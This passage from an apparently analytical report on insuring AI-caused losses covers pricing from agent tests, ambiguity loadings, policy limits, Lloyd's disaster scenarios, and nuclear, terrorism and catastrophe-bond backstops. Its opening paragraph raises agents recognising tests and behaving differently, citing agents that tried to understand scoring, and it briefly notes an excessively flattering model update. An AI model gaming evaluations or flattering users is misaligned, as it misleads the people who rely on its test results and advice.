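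One objection to the proposal is that an agent may recognise a test and behave differently. METR found that the OpenAI agents were trying to understand the scoring, so the worry is not just theoretical. If the bank's agent recognised nine out of ten tests and made no costly mistakes in them, the true expected loss would be $10 million instead of the $1 million estimated from the tests. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the insurer more confident in the wrong figure. If the mistakes were frequent, the insurer could find the problem by comparing test results with records of the agent's actual work.

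AI systems also change during a policy. *Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2026) argues that their rapid development conflicts with insurers' assumption of a stable risk. According to the AIUC report, the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. The report recommends frequent retesting, for example every quarter, but that could miss a short-lived fault. For example, in 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, then withdrew it about a week later.

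Retest results can also be unclear. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would still differ by at least that much, in either direction, about 26% of the time. An insurer that doubled its price based on this result alone might be reacting to chance.

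Test results also depend on the conditions testers choose. In its shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits how much text a model can process to compare models over time. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task they can handle. In the network simulation, AISI allowed 40 times as much text, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that higher limit. A criminal with a larger budget might therefore do better than the test suggests.

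Red teaming has a similar weakness, because the worst failure that testers find is only a lower limit on the worst possible one. An attacker with more time or a new method may do more damage. The AIUC report, however, treats red teaming as a way to find the upper limit of severity.

The accumulation loading is the weakest part of the formula, because tests of individual agents provide no evidence for it. In the earlier example of 1,000 policies, a possible common failure raised the premium from about $11,000 to $60,000, which would require a loading of about 5.5. The correct loading would depend on the chance of the common failure. The AIUC report acknowledges that uncertainty is greatest here. It recommends excluding losses from failures at foundation-model providers for now, and predicts that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse. Its method is therefore best suited to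 frequent accidents at separate companies.

### What each kind of evidence could refute

An insurer can judge evidence by which assumptions that evidence could prove wrong. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence on that basis, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it could refute | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| A well-documented incident | That such an event cannot happen | How often it happens |
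| Claims from many separate customers | The price of frequent mistakes | The chance of a common failure |
| A randomised trial | A large effect from the models in the trial | The effect of later models |
| Success in a capability test | That the model cannot do the task | Whether it would succeed against real defences |
| Public incidents per unit of use | That recorded incidents are growing as fast as use | The true rate or the size of the worst losses |
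| Failure in a capability test | That the model succeeds reliably under those conditions | Whether a newer version would succeed |
| A launch without a catastrophe | That a catastrophe was almost certain to follow | The annual chance of one |

Success in a test is much more informative than failure. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed to complete a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, but the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. An insurer that took the first failure as proof of a lasting limit would have been wrong even about the same model.

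A model launch that isn't followed by a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is evidence against the view that a high score leads directly to disaster, but a short period without one is hardly any evidence against a smaller increase in risk.

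None of this evidence is precise enough to distinguish a 0.4% annual chance of a common failure from a 0.6% chance, and that difference determined the 1-in-200-year loss in the earlier example. The evidence could still change the cover an insurer offers. The insurer might require stronger defences after a successful simulated attack, and after a real breach it might lower the limit for every customer that relies on the same model.

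An insurer can make such decisions with more discipline if it commits to them before seeing the results. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, so readers can tell it apart from the more favourable analysis that came later. An underwriter could likewise record beforehand how many successful attacks in ten would make her reduce a limit. Otherwise, whether she finds three in ten reassuring or alarming could depend on whether she wants to renew the policy.

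## Setting prices and limits when the probability is in doubt

Even after studying the tests and incidents, an insurer might not know whether the annual chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% or 5%. It can quote a price anyway, and how much the doubt affects that price depends mainly on how much capital the insurer holds against the policy.

### A policy with capital behind every dollar

Suppose a policy pays $1 billion if the catastrophe happens during the year and nothing if it does not. The insurer sets aside $1 billion of capital, so it can pay whatever the probability turns out to be, and its investors want an average return of 8% a year on that money. As in the earlier examples, the premium is the expected loss plus the investors' return, which is called cost-of-capital pricing. If the annual chance of a loss is *p*, that gives:

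premium = (*p* × $1 billion) + (8% × $1 billion)

| Annual chance of loss | Expected loss | Return on capital | Premium | Premium as a multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1m | $80m | $81m | 81 |
| 1% | $10m | $80m | $90m | 9 |
| 5% | $50m | $80m | $130m | 2.6 |

The chance of a loss is fifty times higher in the last row than in the first, but the premium is only 1.6 times higher. An insurer that charges $130 million will cover its costs on average at any probability up to 5%, so it doesn't need to know which probability is right.

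The buyer has more reason to care about the probability. If it is 0.1%, the buyer pays 81 times the expected loss, nearly all of it for capital that the insurer will probably never need. A large company could instead save $81 million a year and have $1 billion in a little over 12 years, but its savings would fall short if a catastrophe happened before then.

The example leaves out expenses and partial losses. It also doesn't count the premium towards the $1 billion, though the insurer could. The insurer would then need less of its investors' money, and the premiums at 0.1% and 5% would fall to $75 million and $120 million, with the same ratio between them. The fixed 8% return matters more, because investors who distrust the probability may want a higher one. A rise to 12% would add $40 million to every premium in the table, as much as raising the annual chance of a loss by four percentage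 points.

Cover is cheaper when the same capital also backs other risks, but the premium then depends more heavily on the probability of a loss. If the insurer also covered hurricanes and earthquakes, and the AI policy raised its total capital by only $100 million, the return on that extra capital would cost $8 million. The premium would be $9 million at a probability of 0.1% and $58 million at 5%, or 6.4 times as much.

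The capital requirement can also depend on the probability. An insurer that has no other business and holds only enough capital for its 1-in-200-year loss would hold nothing against a 0.1% chance of a $1 billion loss, but the full $1 billion against a 5% chance. Its premium would be $1 million at 0.1% and $130 million at 5%.

Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, model an insurer that does not rely on a single estimate. It seeks profit but must hold enough capital to pass its survival test across a range of estimates of the probability of ruin. If the estimates ran from 0.1% to 5%, such an insurer would hold the full $1 billion even if it thought 0.1% the most likely, and would charge $81 million instead of $1 million. The extra $80 million is an ambiguity loading, an addition to the premium for doubt about the probability. (Ambiguity is economists' usual word for this kind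 of model uncertainty.)

### How far quiet years should lower the price

An insurer that renews the policy every year has to decide how much to cut the price after each year without a catastrophe. It can use Bayesian updating, in which the underwriter starts with a prior, her belief about the annual rate of catastrophes, and revises it after observing each year's outcome.

The arithmetic is simple if catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate and her prior follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, define the prior. After *n* catastrophes in *T* years, her estimate of the rate is:

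(*a* + *n*) / (*b* + *T*)

It is as if she had already seen *a* catastrophes in *b* years. Her starting estimate is *a*/*b*, and she holds it more firmly when *b* is larger. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* suggests similar methods for software subscriptions, whose sellers can learn from many customers every month. A catastrophe insurer gets only one observation a year, and the table shows how little it can learn from ten years of observations.

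| Underwriter | *a* | *b* | Starting estimate | After 10 quiet years | After 10 years with one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 1 | 20 | 5% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Relaxed and firm | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.2% |
| Relaxed but unsure | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.091% | 1% |

At rates this low, the rate almost equals the annual chance of a catastrophe. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore lower the worried underwriter's premium for the fully backed policy from $130 million to about $113 million. The first such year alone justifies a cut of less than 2%. To cut the price by 10% after one year, she would need a reason beyond the lack of a loss, such as stronger safeguards.

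The new estimate is a weighted average of the prior and the observed rate, with a weight of *b*/(*b* + *T*) on the prior. For the relaxed but unsure underwriter, that weight is still 91% after a decade. The worried underwriter's estimate starts at 50 times the relaxed and firm underwriter's, and is still 34 times as high after ten quiet years and nine times as high after a hundred.

The two relaxed underwriters would quote nearly the same price throughout a quiet decade, but after a catastrophe, one's estimate of the risk would be five times the other's. An insurer should therefore ask its underwriters for their estimate and how much one catastrophe would change it. The size of the change indicates how confident they are in an estimate that claims data cannot yet test.

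### What insurers charged in experiments

Researchers have measured ambiguity loadings by asking insurance professionals to price the same loss with and without a clear probability. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports three such surveys, of actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers. The paper defines a probability as ambiguous when experts disagree widely about it.

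A questionnaire went to 1,165 actuaries, and 463 gave valid answers. One scenario was a warranty on 100,000 computer parts, each costing $100 to repair. Failures were either independent or perfectly correlated (all the parts failed or none did). The survey recorded how much cover the actuaries offered per dollar of premium, and the table converts the medians into a price per unit.

| Stated chance of failure | Expected cost | Independent, known chance | Independent, ambiguous | Correlated, known chance | Correlated, ambiguous |
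|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

When actuaries priced correlated failures, ambiguity about the probability doubled the price at a stated chance of 10%, but raised it about ninefold at 1% and tenfold at 0.1%. The increase was largest for rare losses that hit every customer together, as an AI catastrophe would. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each scenario, so the exact multiples are unreliable. Six others, all given ambiguous versions, refused to insure the risks at all.

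The prices for correlated failures are the better test of attitudes to ambiguity. If failures are independent, a mistake in the shared probability affects all 100,000 warranties, so even an insurer that dislikes only risk has a reason to charge extra when the probability is uncertain. If failures are perfectly correlated, the warranties amount to one $10 million bet, and such an insurer needs only the average probability to set its price, however much the experts disagree.

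Some of the loading may still just reflect the average estimate, which wide disagreement can raise. If one expert puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 10%, an actuary might take 1% as a middle value, since it is ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher. But the average of the two estimates is about 5%.

The underwriters' survey, which drew 171 completed questionnaires from 43 companies, produced smaller loadings. For an underground chemical tank with a 1% chance of a $1 million leak, the answers implied an average premium of $17,500 when the probability and the loss were both clear, $27,000 when the probability was ambiguous, and $32,300 when the loss was also uncertain. The expected loss was $10,000 in every case. The reinsurers' survey showed a similar pattern, but only 9% of those contacted gave valid answers.

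The type of doubt also seems to matter to reinsurers. In interviews, they told Kunreuther and colleagues that they would probably cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that they were missing an important fact or had unreliable information. AI insurers might therefore get more reinsurance by keeping better records of which models their customers use than by refining their estimate of the catastrophe's probability.

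Loadings can also compound. An actuary may add one before passing a price to an underwriter, who adds another without knowing about the first, and a reinsurer may do the same. If each adds 50%, the result is 3.4 times the original figure. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries and underwriters disclose their adjustments to avoid this.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested how 80 US insurance professionals, most of them actuaries, responded to two kinds of ambiguity. Participants priced cover for homes that would each produce a $100,000 claim if damaged by fire, flood or hurricane. Two modelling firms either agreed that the annual chance of damage was 1%, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. Average one-year premiums were 25% higher for the range than for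 the agreed 1%, and 30% higher for the disagreement. The difference between premiums for the range and the disagreement was not statistically significant.

Arithmetic also explains part of these loadings. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which would raise the expected loss by 25% even if insurers had no dislike of ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues repeated their test against this average and still found a significant loading. But they print the average expected loss as $1,125, when a 1.25% chance of a $100,000 claim gives $1,250. If the test used the printed figure, it overstated the loading. The median premiums, which were 50% to 92.5% higher under ambiguity, are stronger evidence of a loading for ambiguity.

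Participants in these studies did not have to compete for customers. If five insurers estimate the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, the buyer will probably get the cheapest quote from the insurer with the 0.2% estimate, even if the true chance is nearer the average of 1.7%. An ambiguity loading helps protect an insurer from winning business because it underestimated the risk, but it also makes the insurer easier to undercut.

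Recent cyber insurance prices suggest that competition can push rates down even when losses are uncertain. *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (Wells, 2026) reports that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, rated the adequacy of cyber prices as "Marginal" and rapidly weakening as rates fell. In the same message, Lloyd's warned that AI was making cyber losses and the extent of cover more uncertain.

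### How a limit makes an infinite average finite

Insurers cannot make up for every kind of doubt by charging more. As Malavasi and colleagues explain, the average of a heavy-tailed loss can be infinite. In that case, no premium is enough for unlimited cover.

Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution, a simple power law, with a minimum of $1 million and an exponent of 0.5. The chance that a loss exceeds *x* million dollars is then 1/√*x*. Half of all losses exceed $4 million, a tenth exceed $100 million, and one in a thousand exceeds $1 trillion. The average loss is infinite because the exponent is below 1.

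Now the insurer sets a limit of $100 million. Its expected payment is the area under the exceedance curve up to the limit. Every loss is at least $1 million, so in millions of dollars the calculation is:

1 + ∫₁¹⁰⁰ *x*^(−0.5) d*x* = 1 + 2(√100 − 1) = 19

With a limit of $100 million, the expected payment is $19 million per loss. Of this, $10 million comes from the tenth of losses that reach the limit, and $9 million comes from the rest. Raising the limit 100-fold, to $10 billion, would raise the expected payment only about tenfold, to $199 million.

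With a limit of $100 million, the insurer needs to know how often losses reach that amount, but no longer how far they exceed it. Two modellers who agree about losses up to the limit will both calculate an expected payment of $19 million, even if one thinks the worst loss is $1 billion and the other thinks it is $1 trillion. Modellers may still disagree about the exponent, with a lower exponent meaning a heavier tail. The expected payment is $5.6 million with an exponent of 1 and $35 million with an exponent of 0.3. If every loss reached the limit, the insurer would pay about five times the $19 million it had expected.

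These figures are for a single loss, so the insurer still has to estimate how many losses there will be in a year. Its records will also be incomplete, because they would show that a tenth of claims reached the $100 million limit but not how large those losses were. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* explains the same problem for subscription customers who reach a usage cap. If the insurer wants to offer higher limits later, it should ask customers for their full losses when they claim.

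### Aggregate limits, exclusions and short terms

An aggregate limit caps the total an insurer pays a customer in the policy period, which a per-claim limit cannot do because it doesn't restrict the number of claims. With an aggregate limit *K* and losses *S*₁ to *S*ₙ, the customer receives the smaller of *K* and the sum of the losses. The most the insurer could owe is the sum of all customers' aggregate limits. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* calls this total a loose bound, because independent customers will almost never all reach their limits together. But in a failure that hits every customer, the insurer might have to pay nearly all of it.

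The contract also has to define what counts as a single event. Suppose a faulty AI update causes 500 wrong decisions at one bank, each costing $100,000. The policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit for each event, and a $10 million aggregate limit. If the update counts as one event, the insurer pays $1 million. If each decision counts separately, the losses above the deductibles total $25 million, and the insurer pays $10 million because of the aggregate limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers consider stating in the policy which common factor joins several losses into one event.

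An exclusion lets the insurer leave an event out of the policy without estimating its probability. For AI, an exclusion can remove much of the value of the cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which recommends excluding failures at foundation-model providers, reports that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. An exclusion also requires the insurer to establish the cause of a loss. If a provider's update makes a model less reliable and the customer's safeguards miss the errors, the insurer and the customer could argue for years over whether the provider's failure caused the loss.

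Short terms limit how long an insurer is committed to a bad price. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 5% a year, a one-year policy has a 5% chance of a loss before renewal, while a ten-year policy at a fixed price has a 40% chance of at least one. In the experiment by Cabantous and colleagues, participants also reported less confidence in their 20-year prices than in their one-year prices.

Renewal helps only if the insurer learns something during the term, for example that a new model has succeeded in a simulated attack. Short terms also protect the insurer less against losses that emerge slowly. An "occurrence" policy covers harm that happens during its term even if the claim arrives years later, so bad medical advice from a model today could lead to claims long after the policy ends. A "claims-made" policy generally covers claims that the customer first receives during its term, which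 lets the insurer finalize its accounts sooner.

An insurer's freedom to leave at renewal puts everyone else at risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of economic output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. It cites the collapse of terrorism cover after September 11, 2001, a loss of insurance that halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

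### Lloyd's disaster scenarios

An insurer can also decide how much business to accept by estimating what a chosen event would cost it. At Lloyd's, groups of investors called syndicates insure risks with their own capital. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* explains that every syndicate must estimate its losses from a set of compulsory events, including a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake, terrorism and cyber events. Syndicates report a further set, which includes liability and aviation disasters, only if their losses would exceed a threshold. Each syndicate also chooses two events that could cause it large losses and that the other scenarios don't cover.

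Lloyd's uses these estimates to limit the business a syndicate can take on. Its July 2026 guidance, *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk*, caps a syndicate's loss from a scenario, as a share of its capital plus forecast profit, at 80% before reinsurance and 30% after.

For a syndicate with $500 million of capital and profit, the caps on the scenario loss are $400 million before reinsurance and $150 million after it. Suppose its customers who depend on one foundation model have policies with combined limits of $600 million, and the scenario assumes that all of them claim in full. The syndicate must then cut those limits by a third, to $400 million, and pass at least $250 million of that to reinsurers. It can work this out without knowing how likely the model is to fail.

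The syndicate still has to decide how bad the failure would be. If it assumes that only half of the $600 million becomes payable, it can keep all its policies and needs reinsurance for only $150 million. Lloyd's asks for a realistic forecast of the maximum loss, not an absolute maximum, so syndicates must judge which outcomes are too extreme to include.

Lloyd's also has a test that uses probabilities. If a syndicate has its own model of claims, its 1-in-500-year claims may not exceed 135% of its 1-in-200-year claims. The earlier insurer with 1,000 policies and a 0.4% chance of a common failure would fail this test by a wide margin, because its 1-in-200-year loss was $15 million and its 1-in-500-year loss would be $1 billion. But if its modellers put the chance at 0.1%, the failure would be too rare to affect either figure and the insurer could pass, although a scenario test would still show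 the $1 billion loss.

Neither the compulsory nor the specialist list has a heading for AI, so a syndicate might report an AI failure under cyber or liability, or as one of the two events it chooses itself. Syndicates with their own capital models are exempt from the 80% and 30% caps on those two events, so they could describe an AI catastrophe to Lloyd's without having to keep the loss below either cap.

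Insurers that consider only a cyber scenario would probably miss a large part of the loss. In the Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026), underwriters considered scenarios in cyber, professional indemnity, product recall, and accident and health insurance. They rated professional indemnity, which covers claims over bad professional work, highest for potential impact.

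With a few exceptions, syndicates at Lloyd's need its express approval before covering war or nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological losses, and must forecast their exposure in each country or region. Lloyd's could control AI cover in the same way, by requiring approval and having syndicates forecast their exposure to each foundation model.

### Does this leave the catastrophe uninsured?

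Limits and exclusions protect insurers by leaving losses with their customers, so critics can fairly object that most of the cost of a catastrophe would be uninsured. If a failed model costs 1,000 companies $5 million each, their policies, each with a $1 million limit, would pay only $1 billion of the $5 billion total.

Removing the limits would not enable the insurer to pay the other $4 billion. If it had $1 billion of capital and had promised to cover every loss in full, it would run out after paying 20 cents on the dollar. Customers with unrelated fire or injury claims would then also have to compete for that $1 billion. With a stated limit, each company at least knows in advance how much of a loss it must bear.

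Capped cover can also help most customers while paying for only a small part of the damage. Suppose the same $5 billion consists of losses of $800,000 at each of 900 small companies and $42.8 million at each of 100 large ones. With $1 million limits per company and no deductibles, insurers pay $820 million, about a sixth of the total, but 90% of the companies recover everything they lost.

This defence does not apply to exclusions. If the policies exclude failures at foundation-model providers, all 1,000 companies recover nothing from such a failure, and the critics are right. An insurer that fears one could cover it up to a smaller limit instead of excluding it. With a limit of $100,000 a customer, it would owe at most $100 million on 1,000 policies. If the insurer backed the full limit with capital costing 8%, the premium for this part of the cover would be $8,100 a policy at an annual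 probability of 0.1%, and $13,000 at 5%. Many customers might refuse to pay that for $100,000 of cover, but the insurer could offer it without knowing which probability was right.

Higher limits would require more capital. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and models. It also predicts that covering the most extreme losses, such as those from biological weapons or the collapse of critical infrastructure, will require money from other sources, including catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

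## Who can carry the losses that private insurers cannot

Investors or governments can help cover a catastrophe that an insurer could not afford to pay for. Their money does not make the probability of a catastrophe any less uncertain, but they may accept a loss that an insurer cannot price. Nuclear, terrorism and cyber insurance already use outside money in this way, and most proposals for AI copy one of them.

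### Is there too little private capital?

In September 2026 the reinsurer Swiss Re published a study of connected risks with the London School of Economics. Hinton (2026) reports in *Swiss Re*, an article for a cyber insurance news site, that the study argues some losses, including "extreme cyber accumulation" and pandemics, "by definition exceed the private-sector risk-bearing capacity". Cyber losses can accumulate because cloud infrastructure is concentrated, with three companies controlling 70% of it worldwide in 2024. Swiss Re wants governments, insurers and capital markets to share such losses.

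Swiss Re's claim that extreme losses by definition exceed private insurers' capacity is hard to test, because any loss that insurers managed to pay would not count as extreme. Hinton's account gives no figure for the loss or the capacity. Henderson and colleagues thought insurers could manage even a $200 billion cyber event, so Swiss Re's claim is most plausible for larger events, about which there is the least evidence.

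Insurers may not lack capital for smaller losses. In a report on the boom in infrastructure spending, Swiss Re Institute (2026) says the main constraint on insurers' growth is insurability rather than the availability of capital. The two positions are compatible if investors will fund risks that insurers can model but not unlimited losses from a common failure. Swiss Re also has an interest in the answer, since a government backstop would pay losses that might otherwise fall on reinsurers. As early as 2017, it suggested there might be a case for a cyber backstop, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Despite Its Complexities, Insurers Can Come To Grips With Cyber Risk* (2017).

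### How reactor owners share liability

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit what nuclear companies would owe the public after an accident and to make sure that money was available up to the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Private insurance pays first, up to $500 million per site. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor. With a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers total about $16.3 billion. The industry's liability stops there, and Congress decides whether to pay more. The government's authority to bring new reactors into the scheme expires at the end of 2065.

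The second layer solves much of the capital shortage, because it raises more than 30 times what the private insurance provides. It also requires no estimate of the chance of an accident, since owners pay only after one. But no money is set aside in advance, and each owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

An insurer does have to price the first layer of nuclear cover. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025 for its $500 million of cover. Before expenses and smaller claims, that premium would pay for one full loss per site every 333 years. It is also far below the $40 million a year needed for an 8% return on $500 million. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers whose capital also backs other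 business.

The Act also solves the problem of silent cover. Reactor owners accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and every other property and liability policy in the United States excludes nuclear accidents, so insurers know which policies would pay. The cover includes accidents caused by thieves or saboteurs, so nobody has to determine whether misuse or failure caused an accident before paying the victims.

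Only the first layer, the insurers' own coverage, has ever paid claims. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, which would leave Congress or the victims to bear at least $42 billion.

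Critics call this limit a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay for the worst accidents they could cause. Supporters reply that victims get money faster and more reliably than through ordinary lawsuits. Removing the limit might not get victims more money, since a company with $10 billion of assets cannot pay a $90 billion judgment. But the limit does make nuclear power cheaper for its owners than if they had to insure the whole loss.

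The Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty, commits public money in advance. Private insurance pays at least €700 million, the country's government at least €500 million, and the member governments together at least €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). The €1.5 billion total is much smaller than the American one, but the public money does not depend on a vote after the accident. A radioactive release is easier to recognise than an "AI incident", and the same paper warns that an AI version of the treaty could lead to disputes over what counts as one.

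### Public money for terrorism losses

The US terrorism programme, which Congress created in 2002, splits each insurer's loss with the government. The insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business. The government then pays 80% of the rest if losses across the industry exceed $200 million. An insurer that had collected $1 billion in those premiums and then lost $700 million would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles owe any more, and policyholders bear the excess.

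Insurers pay nothing for this protection in advance. If their own share of the losses from an attack is below a level set by a formula, the Treasury must recover some of its spending through a surcharge on commercial policies. Much of the money is therefore more like a loan that other policyholders repay.

The programme expires at the end of 2027. On September 28, 2026, the Senate voted to extend it to 2034, as Hemenway reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026). The House had passed its own extension to 2034 in June by 373 votes to 15, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*. Congress still has to agree on one text because the bills differ.

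An insurers' association told Hemenway that the programme had operated at virtually no cost to taxpayers. No attack has ever triggered it, so its past cost is little guide to what the guarantee might cost in future. The programme has kept terrorism cover on sale even though modellers cannot show how often a very large attack will happen. An insurer whose own loss is capped needs to know much less about the likelihood and size of extreme losses.

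In Britain, insurers and the government set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs in London had led reinsurers to withdraw terrorism cover. Pool Re is a mutual, owned by the insurers it reinsures against terrorism. Each member first pays its own losses up to a deductible. Pool Re pays next, from a fund built out of past premiums and from reinsurance it has bought. If that money runs out, the Treasury lends it whatever it needs, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. The law behind the scheme has no expiry date.

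The American terrorism insurance programme and Britain's Pool Re provide capital but little information about how likely an attack is. Neither was designed for AI, and both would leave large gaps. The American programme pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism, which requires an intention to coerce civilians or influence the government. Accidents and attacks by criminals who wanted only a ransom would not qualify. The Treasury may not certify even a clear attack, and it never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Pool Re covers physical damage from a terrorist cyberattack but not the loss of data alone.

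### Cyber catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond moves part of an insurer's loss to investors. They put up the principal, which a separate company holds in safe assets, and the insurer pays them a regular sum (the coupon) for taking the risk. If a defined disaster happens during the bond's term, usually about three years, the insurer receives some or all of the principal. The insurer pays losses below the trigger, and investors pay losses above it, up to the principal. Because the principal is already set aside, the insurer does not depend on investors being able to pay after a disaster.

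The insurer Beazley sold the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023, raising $45 million to pay claims from a single event once they exceeded $300 million. At least five insurers and reinsurers have issued securities that pass cyber risk to investors since the start of that year, according to the Geneva Association. In late 2023 the insurer AXIS sold a $75 million bond that paid investors 9.75% a year on top of the return on the safe assets backing it, and Beazley sold a $140 million bond that paid 13% on the same basis. Payouts to the insurers from these two bonds, like the first, depended on the insurers' own claims, whereas the reinsurer Hannover Re raised $13.75 million with a bond linked to cloud outages.

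These sums are small compared with the estimated losses from cyber catastrophes. A hundred bonds of $140 million would raise $14 billion, about half of one $30 billion estimate for a 1-in-250-year insured loss in the United States. The Geneva Association argues that growth will require more standard policies, better risk models and an easier way for investors to resell the bonds. Cyber bonds can ease a shortage of capital, but they remain small because too little is known about the risk.

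### Four proposals for AI

The main proposals for AI adapt these arrangements. The table shows how each might divide a loss.

| Proposal | Pays first | Pays next | Where liability stops | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer liability with compulsory insurance | The developer's insurer | The developer, if it owes more than its cover | A cap set by law | A reason to buy cover, but no capital of its own |
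| A mutual owned by developers | The mutual's reserves | Other members, through extra charges | The total that members have agreed to pay | Some capital and some knowledge |
| AI catastrophe bonds | The developer, below the trigger | Investors | The bonds' principal | Capital |
| A government backstop | Developers and insurers, up to a deductible | The government | A cap set by law, if there is one | Capital |

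### Developer liability and compulsory insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wants Congress to treat developers of the most advanced models much as it treats nuclear reactor owners. Liability would be strict, so a developer would owe compensation even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. It would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer and not from its customers or suppliers, and it would be capped. The rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected.

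Exclusive liability would help insurers with accumulation. If a faulty model harmed the clients of 1,000 businesses, the liability claims would fall on the developer's policy instead of on 1,000 others. Many insurers could still face claims for the businesses' own losses from interrupted work. Exclusivity also gives customers less reason to be careful, since a hospital that used a model recklessly would owe its patients nothing if a catastrophe resulted. Trout answers that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and increasingly so as models become more autonomous. That argument is more persuasive when the model is faulty than when a customer switches off its safeguards.

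Trout gives several reasons for making insurance compulsory. A developer cannot pay damages greater than its assets, so liability alone gives it too little reason to be careful. The developers that move fastest may also be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would show them an insurer's estimate of it before anything goes wrong. If every developer had to buy cover, insurers would not have to worry that only the riskiest would apply.

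A law can require developers to buy more insurance than anyone is able to sell. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. That amount is 4,000 times the highest limit reported for Munich Re's policy on model errors. At the 8% return used earlier, backing all of it with capital would cost one developer $16 billion a year. Lawmakers would have to choose a much lower cap, find another source of money or accept that some developers would close.

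*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also considers nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI. Critics point out that nuclear weapons have physical limits and central control that AI lacks, and the paper responds that it compares AI only with civilian power stations. It concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear accident. The two industries also differ in their number of companies. If five AI developers shared a second layer of $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion, about 19 times what an owner promises for one reactor.

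### A mutual owned by developers

In his later article on insurance as regulation, Trout proposes a law that would encourage developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. The insurer would cover only a few major developers, and only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He would bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it insures, because the risk would stay with that company.

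The American nuclear industry has a similar mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It is the only company that sells the $1.06 billion of property insurance that reactor owners must hold to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a site after an accident. Its members must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. According to Trout, a company once ignored warnings, and the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

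An AI mutual could address part of the knowledge problem. Members would have a financial reason to report near misses to one another, since each would help pay for the others' disasters. A mutual with no competitors also has less reason to underprice coverage to win customers. But a few years of data from a handful of developers would still not be enough to estimate the annual chance of a catastrophe.

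The mutual's capital could also shrink when members needed it. After a catastrophe at one developer, governments might halt similar models everywhere and investors might sell shares in every AI company. Suppose five members have each promised $3 billion, but the accident bankrupts the one responsible and two others can pay only half. The mutual would collect $9 billion of its $15 billion. Reactor owners face a similar danger, but they spread the charge across 95 reactors.

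### AI catastrophe bonds

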